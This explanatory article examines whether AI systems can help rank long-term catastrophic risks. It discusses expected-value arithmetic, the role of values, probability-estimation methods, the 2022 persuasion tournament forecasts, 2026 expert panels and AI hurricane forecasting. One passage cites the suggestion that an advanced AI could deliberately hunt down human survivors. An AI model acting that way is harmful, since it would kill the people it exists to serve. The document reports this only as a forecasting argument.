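# Can AI systems reliably help rank long-term risks? The evidence, and the limits of delegating the judgement

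## What it takes to rank long-term risks, and what AI is asked to do

Risk ranking means putting hazards in order of priority, usually by combining the probability of each with the harm it would do. Insurers and safety engineers do this routinely, using long records of past losses. Governments, charitable funders and researchers have a harder task when they compare pandemics, nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and climate extremes, because the worst forms of these dangers have never occurred and may be decades away. Some researchers now propose giving part of the work to AI systems, especially language models, which train on large amounts of text and answer questions in words and numbers. Others fear that people will rely on answers nobody can check. Ranking these risks involves several distinct tasks, and AI may suit some of them much better than others.

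A *long-term risk* is one whose probability people estimate for a period of decades or centuries. A *global catastrophic risk* is a possible event that would kill or seriously harm a large share of humanity. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Sources set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field that studies these dangers, note that definitions tend to require a loss on the order of 10% of human life, or about 800 million deaths today. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example. MIT FutureTech, a research group, set the threshold at one million deaths or $100 billion in losses when it surveyed 272 AI experts, according to GlobeNewswire's *International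 AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Those experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level on current trends. One million deaths is several hundred times fewer than a tenth of humanity, so their estimates don't apply to a loss on that larger scale.

### Five steps from evidence to order

Producing a ranking takes five steps:

1. **Gathering evidence**: collecting the records, studies and opinions that bear on each hazard.
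2. **Estimating probability**: putting a number on the chance that the event happens within a stated period.
3. **Estimating severity**: working out how much harm would follow if it did.
4. **Weighing outcomes**: deciding how much different harms matter, such as deaths now against deaths later.
5. **Ordering**: sorting the hazards by the result.

Ordering the risks is arithmetic once the other steps are done. Weighing outcomes is a different kind of step, because no amount of data can settle how much each outcome matters.

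A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* did most of this in 2026. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* (2026) reported that the commission's 35 members forecast how many years of healthy life the world could lose to 17 threats by 2100. They had started from hundreds of candidates and, according to Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), kept those with large expected harm, enough data to model and a realistic policy response. The data requirement can exclude a danger that has left no records before anyone estimates its probability.

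The estimate for malicious use of AI is about 10.4 billion healthy years lost, roughly level with obesity and with natural pandemics. The obesity figure is based on extensive observation, but the AI figure is theoretical because no malicious AI event of global size has happened yet. The forecasters the commission consulted also disagreed widely about the AI figure. A table showing only the two numbers would hide this difference in evidence. The commission's stated goal is to prompt action, and it does not present the 17 threats as a ranking.

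### Three invented hazards

A made-up example shows how easily a ranking can change. The usual method ranks hazards by expected deaths, which is each hazard's probability multiplied by its death toll.

| Hazard | Chance per century | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| B | 20% | 100 million | 20 million |
| C | 5% | 800 million | 40 million |

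The order is A, C, B. If A's probability is really 0.1%, its expected deaths drop to 8 million and the order becomes C, B, A. A ties with C at a probability of 0.5% and with B at 0.25%, so a drop of slightly more than a quarter of a percentage point can move it from first to last.

A thousand years without the event would be almost no help in telling a 1% chance per century from a 0.1% chance, because the probability of such a quiet period is 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. Definitions also affect the ranking. A study that adopts the 10% line would exclude hazard B, which falls far short of it, even though B's expected toll is higher than A's in the revised table.

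### Where values come in

Ranking risks by expected deaths involves a value judgement, because it treats a 1% chance of losing everyone as exactly as bad as the certain loss of 80 million people. Many people would disagree. Some think extinction is worse than its death toll because it would also end human history and leave humanity's projects unfinished. Others think the only harm is the deaths and suffering of the people alive at the time.

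Counting future people makes a bigger difference. This example keeps A at 0.1%, where it came last, and assumes that humanity recovers from B and C. If the toll of extinction also includes everyone who would otherwise have been born, A returns to first place once those people number more than 32 billion. Adding the 8 billion people alive today makes 40 billion, and 0.1% of that is 40 million, the same as C. At roughly 130 million births a year, it would take about 250 years for 32 billion people to be born.

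Cremer and Kemp cite a much larger population, a low-range estimate of 10^16 future lives by the researcher Jason Matheney. With that number, A would still rank first even if its probability were four in a billion per century. The choice of whom to count then determines the ranking, and careful work on probabilities is unlikely to change it.

Cremer and Kemp object to this kind of hidden decision. They had already made the argument in their 2021 preprint, against what they call the techno-utopian approach. They describe it as a blend of three beliefs: that there is great value in moving beyond present human biology, that morality means maximising total well-being across as many lives as possible, and that effects on the far future often outweigh effects on people now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk covers any permanent failure to reach "technological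 maturity". Few people would group a nuclear war that kills everyone with a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology, but Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition counts both as existential catastrophes.

Later definitions refer more vaguely to the loss of humanity's "potential" or "expected value". Cremer and Kemp think this makes matters worse, because researchers can't list the threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is, and they then don't make that decision openly. They want researchers to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction, state their assumptions, and let a much wider public deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

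The paper drew sharp replies. Cremer announced it to the effective altruism community (people who try to work out where money and effort do most good) in the post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), where one commenter called it poorly argued. The commenter wrote that the paper took on too much at once, often supported its objections with a citation or two instead of arguing for them, and skipped over the difficulty of giving future generations a place in a democratic process.

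That last complaint is strong, because a public assembly contains only living people, and it is the weight given to future people that moves hazard A from last place to first. The arithmetic above also counts against part of Cremer and Kemp's case, because 32 billion ordinary people over a few centuries are enough to return A to first place, and caring about them requires no techno-utopian beliefs. They are still right on the narrower claim that somebody's values enter every ranking, and that readers can only argue with those values if they can see them.

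### Where the probabilities come from

Ranking risks takes estimates of their likelihood as well as values. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and classified the methods behind them, along with some that researchers could use but had not. They rated each method informally. In the table below, "rigour" means making good use of scarce evidence, and "accessibility" means that a small research group could manage the method.

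| Method | How it yields a probability | Main weakness | Rigour | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from humanity's place in its own history | No evidence about any actual hazard | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extend past frequencies, or multiply the chances along a chain of events | Results swing with the modeller's assumptions | Low | High |
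| Fault trees | Work backwards from a failure through "and" and "or" branches | Poor at handling causes that depend on one another | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Link causes by conditional probabilities and update them | Starting guesses dominate when evidence is thin | High to medium | Low |
| Adapted large models | Push climate, epidemic or asteroid models to extremes | Extreme outputs may be model failures | High | Very low |
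| Individual judgement | One expert names a figure | Overconfidence, and reasoning left unstated | Low to medium | High |
| Opinion surveys | Average many experts | Experts share biases and influence one another | Medium | Medium |
| Weighted aggregation | Give more say to people with better records | Nobody has a record on extinction | Low to medium | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Train experts, let them compare reasons and revise | Expensive, with pressure to agree | High to medium | Low |
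| Prediction markets | Read the odds from what traders will pay | No payout after extinction, and biased long-range prices | Medium | Medium |

No method is best overall, and each scores low on at least one criterion. Two sets of researchers estimated the risk that experiments on modified influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same toy model, which combined the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus with the chance that containment then fails. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, whereas a factor of ten was enough to move hazard A from the top of the list to the bottom.

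Historical records also can't include a catastrophe that would have prevented observers from existing, so they look the same whether such events are rare or common. Beard and colleagues call this the "anthropic shadow". Near misses help a little, because an asteroid that passes close by is some evidence of how often asteroids hit.

For many hazards, the probability estimate is an opinion. In the review, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective judgement, and for AI every source did. Combining experts' opinions can also produce inconsistent estimates. If their median probability that someone builds superintelligence is multiplied by their median probability that it would then cause extinction, the product can differ a good deal from the median they give when asked directly about extinction from superintelligence.

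Experts' answers also depend on how the question is asked. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dispute that it could happen. After he challenged them to give a fundamental reason why not and had them think through what properties such a disease would need, all but one came to accept that it was possible.

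Beard and colleagues would like to see more structured questioning of this kind, especially the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see anonymous summaries of one another's reasons between rounds. When they wrote, nobody had used it to quantify existential risk. The MIT FutureTech survey has since used the Delphi method, though it set a much lower bar for catastrophe.

### Checking a forecast

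We can check everyday forecasts by waiting for the outcomes and keeping score. A *resolved question* is a forecasting question whose answer is now known. With enough resolved questions, we can measure *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty should happen. Calibration isn't enough by itself, since someone who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without providing any information about the particular case.

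The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an election win that happens and 30% to a strike that does not. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Someone who answered 50% to both would average 0.25.

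If one forecaster gives hazard A a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the century passes safely, the same scoring method gives them 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect and they differ by less than a ten-thousandth, although one forecast puts A at the top of the ranking and the other puts it at the bottom. Telling the forecasters apart would take hundreds of similar questions, and nobody has that many resolved questions about the end of civilisation. Over 500 questions, a true chance of 1% would produce about five events, and a true chance of 0.1% would produce half of one on average.

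Trusting forecasters who have done well on ordinary questions may not solve this problem, because their skill may not extend to long-term risks. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project used Brier scores to identify *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Beard and colleagues report that the superforecasters' advantage shrank considerably on questions more than 12 months ahead, and they see no obvious way to work out how short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. The same doubt applies to the estimates of extinction risk that experts and superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

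### What AI could add, and the worry about delegation

The first argument for using AI is that people rank long-term risks poorly on their own. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," the Harvard risk analyst James Hammitt told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (2026). A model that starts each estimate from a *base rate*, meaning how often events of that kind have happened before, has at least some protection against overrating new and frightening risks. It can also read far more than any human panel. The textbook AI Safety Book says AI can help with forecasting by combining information from many sources and by prompting human forecasters to consider questions and risks they would have missed. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that good forecasts of new technologies would help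 people prepare in time, and that AI systems with strong track records could bring parties who distrust one another closer to shared expectations.

The best argument for using AI may come from the ratings by Beard and colleagues, though they did not write with AI in mind. The methods they rated best overall take more resources than small groups have. Assembling the superforecasting team took four years. In a Bayesian network, a single event with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 conditional probabilities, and no panel of professors will answer that many questions. A language model will answer them all at little cost, then answer them again with one assumption changed, which is how an analyst would discover that hazard A's rank depends on the range between 0.25% and 0.5%. Two researchers waited two years before asking experts about sea-level rise again to see whether their views were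 stable, a check that takes an afternoon with a model. AI forecasters also now match the best human ones, at least on questions that resolve within months.

All of this concerns AI as an aid. Concerns begin with *delegation*, when people let a model's output settle a step of the judgement instead of using it to inform their own decision. Delegation goes together with *overreliance*, which means accepting the output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists call the underlying tendency *automation bias*.

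Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has validated a method for estimating the probability of existential risk from AI. They write that people trust probabilities because most of the ones they see come from tested methods, but a probability can also be just a guess. In their view, an official who acts on a probability owes the public an explanation, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster. They don't object to quantified forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that does it. Their argument is about human estimates, but it also applies to estimates made by AI systems.

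Rerunning a model does not resolve that complaint. An average of many opinions is more accurate than a single one when their errors are independent, but a thousand runs of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so they may agree closely and still be wrong.

How much harm delegation does depends on the step. If a model gathers evidence, a person can check the sources. If it estimates the chance of an event next spring, the estimate can be scored once spring is over. An estimate of the chance of extinction within the century can't be tested that way, and there is nothing to test the weighing of outcomes against. A funder who asks a model which risk should come first delegates all five steps at once. The model's ranking will depend on an assumption about whether, and how much, people not yet born count, and the funder may never learn what that assumption was.

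## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: how people have ranked these risks

We need a human ranking of long-term risks to judge whether a machine's ranking is an improvement. The most thorough one comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The organisers asked 169 people to estimate the chances of disaster from nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI, and offered them money for persuading one another.

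Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said that before it many people quoted the personal estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and that he could find no systematic survey covering several hazards at once (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Existing estimates of "AI risk" were also hard to compare, because the term covered everything from AI that annoys people to AI that kills everyone. The tournament defined a *catastrophe* as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

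### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in its account of the nuclear results. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the table in that write-up shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the first count must be right.

The organisers recruited experts by advertising and approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that study existential risk. Williams warns in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* against treating these experts as typical of their fields. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert group probably over-represented people who already took extinction seriously.

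The forecasters worked through four stages. They first answered alone, and then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, and the members argued again and revised their answers. Teams also wrote up the best arguments for high and low forecasts. The organisers report medians (the middle answer in each group) from the final stage. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

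### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to these risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Each forecaster gave their own estimate and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores.

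Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but predicts that the median superforecaster will say 0.5% and the median expert 2%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. The forecaster's score depends on how close the two predictions came to those medians, not on the personal estimate of 5%, so it can be calculated without waiting until 2100. The organisers also offered prizes for good written arguments, to give forecasters a reason to explain their own estimates as well as guess what others thought.

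Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who can predict careful forecasters' answers are likely to be careful forecasters themselves. Hadshar reports some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for long-range ones.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. If reciprocal scores do predict long-range accuracy, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

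There are good reasons to hesitate. The top fifth of AI experts is five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so familiarity may explain some of their advantage. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, also reports that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake lowers a reciprocal score whether or not the worry is justified.

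### The estimates

The table gives each group's median probability by 2100. For each named hazard, the expert figure comes only from specialists in that hazard: about 30 people for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and 7 for pathogens.

| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
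| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Climate change is missing from the ranking because the tournament did not ask for the chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity, though it did ask about temperatures and clean technology.

The pathogen figures, unlike the others, came from private surveys before and after the tournament. The organisers worried that debating the deadliest possible pandemics would give someone dangerous ideas, so they kept these questions out of the debate and didn't ask for written reasons. Half of the 14 biorisk experts skipped the second survey.

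The "any cause" row comes from a separate question and is not a sum of the other rows. The superforecasters' extinction figures for the four hazards add up to about 0.47%, compared with the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and some forecasters may have had unlisted dangers in mind. Still, a ranking based on this table uses figures that account for less than half of the superforecasters' total.

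### Did the groups agree on the order?

The superforecasters and experts agreed only in part. For catastrophe, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first, followed by AI, natural pathogens and engineered pathogens. The experts ranked AI first, followed by nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and natural pathogens. Their rankings for extinction were closer. Both groups put AI first and natural pathogens last, but the experts put engineered pathogens second and nuclear weapons third, while the superforecasters had those two the other way round.

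Another problem with the experts' order is that it combines estimates from different groups. Seven biorisk experts gave the 1% for engineered pathogens, and 13 nuclear experts gave the 0.55% for nuclear weapons. Forecasters who gave high figures for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others too, so a difference between two panels may be due mostly to who was on them rather than to the hazards. Williams writes that every type of participant considered biological risk the least likely of the three man-made risks to cause extinction. That is not true of the specialists' medians in the table, though it may well be true when all 80 experts are treated as one group.

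The order also changes with the forecast date. For catastrophe by 2030, both groups ranked nuclear weapons above AI, and the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe fifty times as likely (0.5% against 0.01%). For catastrophe by 2050, the experts ranked AI higher, at 5% against 3.4% for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters still ranked nuclear weapons higher at every date through 2100, but for 2100 they put the nuclear risk at less than twice the AI risk.

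AI ranks higher on the superforecasters' list for extinction than on their list for catastrophe. Dividing their median extinction estimate by their median catastrophe estimate helps explain why. Their figures imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 and one catastrophic engineered pandemic in 80. The expert figures imply one in four for AI, one in 15 for nuclear weapons and one in three for engineered pandemics. The two groups therefore roughly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is to lead to extinction, but they disagree widely about engineered pandemics. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI scored highest on extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

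The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophe. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion put nuclear risk first. Superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as AI catastrophe, yet they gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000 and of the researchers' time. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded. A funder who saw only a list of their probabilities, however accurate, would have misunderstood what they recommended.

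### Four months of argument

The tournament was supposed to bring the groups together, and it mostly failed. Neither side materially moved the other, Karger and colleagues report.

In the team write-ups, forecasters who doubted the risk from AI argued that killing everyone is extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by going after them. Those who were more worried answered that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, and that it might only need to succeed once. On nuclear war, the forecasters disagreed about the base rate. Most said it was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the 10% threshold, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. They also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could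 cause one, and others doubted that even a global war would.

How far superforecasters and experts disagreed seems to depend at least as much on a risk's severity as on whether it has a precedent. For every hazard, the two groups were further apart on extinction than on catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten argues that they agreed wherever there was good historical data and split over things that had never happened, but this is only partly right. Historical records imply roughly a 20% to 24% chance that a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Both groups went well below that, citing modern medicine, but the superforecasters said 3.63% and the experts 8.14%. Those estimates differ by a little over a factor of two, about the same as the gap on nuclear catastrophe, which has no precedent.

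Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in the forecasts is easier to explain if people were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were weighing evidence evenly. Forecasters may have felt freer to do this because no result could embarrass them for decades. In support of this explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

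Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that nobody in the discussions seemed to have much expertise in machine learning. Participants also dropped out, at rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, according to a commenter on the institute's announcement.

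A follow-up study is some evidence against McCluskey's explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them focus on that subject alone. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. According to Karger, the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and came to understand each other's arguments, but their forecasts barely converged.

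The participants also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Karger put the initial gap between the two groups at about 25 percentage points, and the best crux they found was expected to close it by about one point. If that is right, evidence from the next few years won't resolve much of their disagreement.

### The first 38 answers

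In 2025 the organisers checked the forecasts for 38 of 172 questions (other accounts count 59, presumably because many questions covered several dates) and published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

Both groups also badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard language-model tests, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

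| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were level overall. This may be partly because experts were more over-optimistic about clean technology, though both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

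Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

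The most important result for ranking risks is that forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. Forecasters' records so far give no reason to prefer an estimate of 3% for extinction from AI to one of 0.38%, or the reverse.

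The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress is some reason to doubt their low estimate of AI risk, but their own answers suggest that it does not discredit the estimate entirely. In the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered a survey had a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the organisers asked them in that survey to assume that AI able to replace human labour, or to change the world as profoundly, would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The AI experts gave 2% without that assumption and 6% with it. The mistake about speed explains some of the gap between the groups, but most of it remains when both assume the same arrival date. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly kept their estimates.

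### New estimates in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in regular waves. The wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe, again with the 10% threshold. Panel members answered once for a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and once for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

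| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | about 67% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

The last column matters most for ranking the risks. A hazard with two thirds of the total must come first, while one with 30% might come first or might come behind nuclear war. So for these experts AI's rank can depend on how fast AI improves by 2030, and forecasters got the speed of AI progress wrong in 2022.

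In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the risk at 12% by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of progress. That is higher than the 2026 panel's figure even for rapid progress. The difference doesn't show that experts changed their minds, because the panels contain different people and the 2026 question counted only catastrophes that AI causes directly.

The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. So superforecasters are less worried than experts about the extreme outcomes, which decide a ranking of global catastrophes, but not about all harm from AI.

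### Should anyone use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody has validated a method for estimating existential risk from AI, and they could find plenty of support in the tournament. The 2025 scoring found no link between short-run forecasting skill and long-run views, which was one possible source of validation.

Karger gives a different reason for publishing numbers. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people who argue about policy already rely on forecasts but rarely say what those forecasts are. People at a congressional hearing on AI assume the risk is big enough to discuss, but nobody has to say whether that means 2% or 40%. With published figures, a reader can say "I am much less concerned than these people" and explain why. The experts and the superforecasters "might both be wrong", but their figures give people a starting point for the argument. Karger compares such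 forecasts with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

The comparison with inflation is weak on the point that matters to Narayanan and Kapoor, because statistical agencies publish the actual inflation rate and economists can check how accurate the expectations were. Karger also admits that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, since most evidence on forecasting comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%.

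In one experiment, the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, and their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, but the tournament did not measure it, and even a tenfold effect could reorder a list like the one above.

Karger's narrower claim is better supported, and the follow-up study is the best evidence for it. Because the 22 participants had to give numbers, they discovered that both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, of AI causing extinction or some other severe collapse within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement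 was about timing, which they could have missed if they had only called themselves "worried" and "sceptical".

The two positions are largely compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor object to officials who justify a policy with a probability they can't explain, and Karger doesn't recommend that either. He notes that US intelligence agencies never really adopted crowd forecasts, partly because decision-makers wanted reasons and wouldn't "take a number and run", and he thinks that might be a good thing. But a funder with a fixed budget has to put some hazard first, and refusing to write down a probability only hides the estimate behind that choice. The team write-ups may be more useful to that funder than the medians. They show, for instance, that much of the dispute over nuclear extinction is about models of nuclear winter, which climate scientists can examine and improve without waiting for 2100.

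## Storms, wars and research papers: machine assessment built on reliable records

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to argue about catastrophes that have left almost no data. One proposal is to have AI systems work out the risks from reliable source data. We can test this idea on subjects that leave records. Machines now forecast hurricanes from excellent records and armed conflict from patchy ones, and they sort research papers on existential risk using the opinions of volunteers. The hurricane forecasts are by far the most impressive, but good data explains only part of their success.

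### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters have to predict a storm's track (where it goes) and its intensity (its strongest sustained wind). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that US forecasters now consult. DeepMind trained it on about 20 terabytes of reconstructed global weather starting in 1979, with wind, temperature, pressure and other quantities recorded every six hours at points roughly 28 km apart. It also used an expert-compiled database of nearly 5,000 past storms, which takes up only about 10 megabytes.

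The model takes the two latest states of the atmosphere and predicts the next one, six hours later, along with the position, strength and size of any storm. It then repeats the step from its own prediction until it reaches 15 days. A random element makes each run differ. If 15 out of 50 runs predict hurricane winds in a town, the forecast probability for that town is 30%.

In training, DeepMind scored the model with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the wind exceeds 50 knots or 51 knots, and a lower total is better.

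Google DeepMind has raised the number of runs per storm from 50 to 1,000 this year, according to its *WeatherNext* (2026). The extra runs are more likely to include outcomes from the tail, which are extreme and improbable. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs, but a 63% chance in 1,000. More runs don't help if the model has the underlying chance wrong.

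Alet and colleagues fixed their AI model's design using storms from 2022, then tested the model on later years. Before each test year, they retrained it on data ending with the previous year to guard against data leakage. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day track forecasts missed by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading global system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The European system matched the AI model's five-day accuracy only about 3.75 days ahead, so the AI model gave roughly 30 more hours of equally accurate warning.

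Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI weather models have tended to underestimate how strong storms are. One cause is that the weather data they are trained on uses a grid with points 28 km apart, which is too coarse to capture the fastest winds near a storm's centre. DeepMind largely overcame this by training on the 20 terabytes of weather data and the 10 megabytes of storm records at the same time. The weather data was reliable for storms' tracks but misleading about their strength, and nobody could have learned that without separate measurements of real storms.

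### How forecasters keep score

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and wind speed at eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare every forecast with the "best track", a careful reconstruction of what the storm did. They also calculate *skill*, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than a simple baseline's. For tracks, the baseline uses the storm's current motion and the typical paths of past storms, but no information about the present atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that the official Atlantic track forecasts for 2025 had a skill of 72% two days ahead, which means their error was a little over a quarter of the baseline's.

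The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts that year, well below the usual total of about 325. Even a slow year gives hundreds of chances to test a forecaster or a model. DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead.

The model did even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and a weighted blend of several models did best.

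Users need forecasts to be consistent as well as accurate. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western islands of Hawaii in September, had the smallest average error of any model, but they jumped around from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An official who has to order an evacuation may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't change every six hours.

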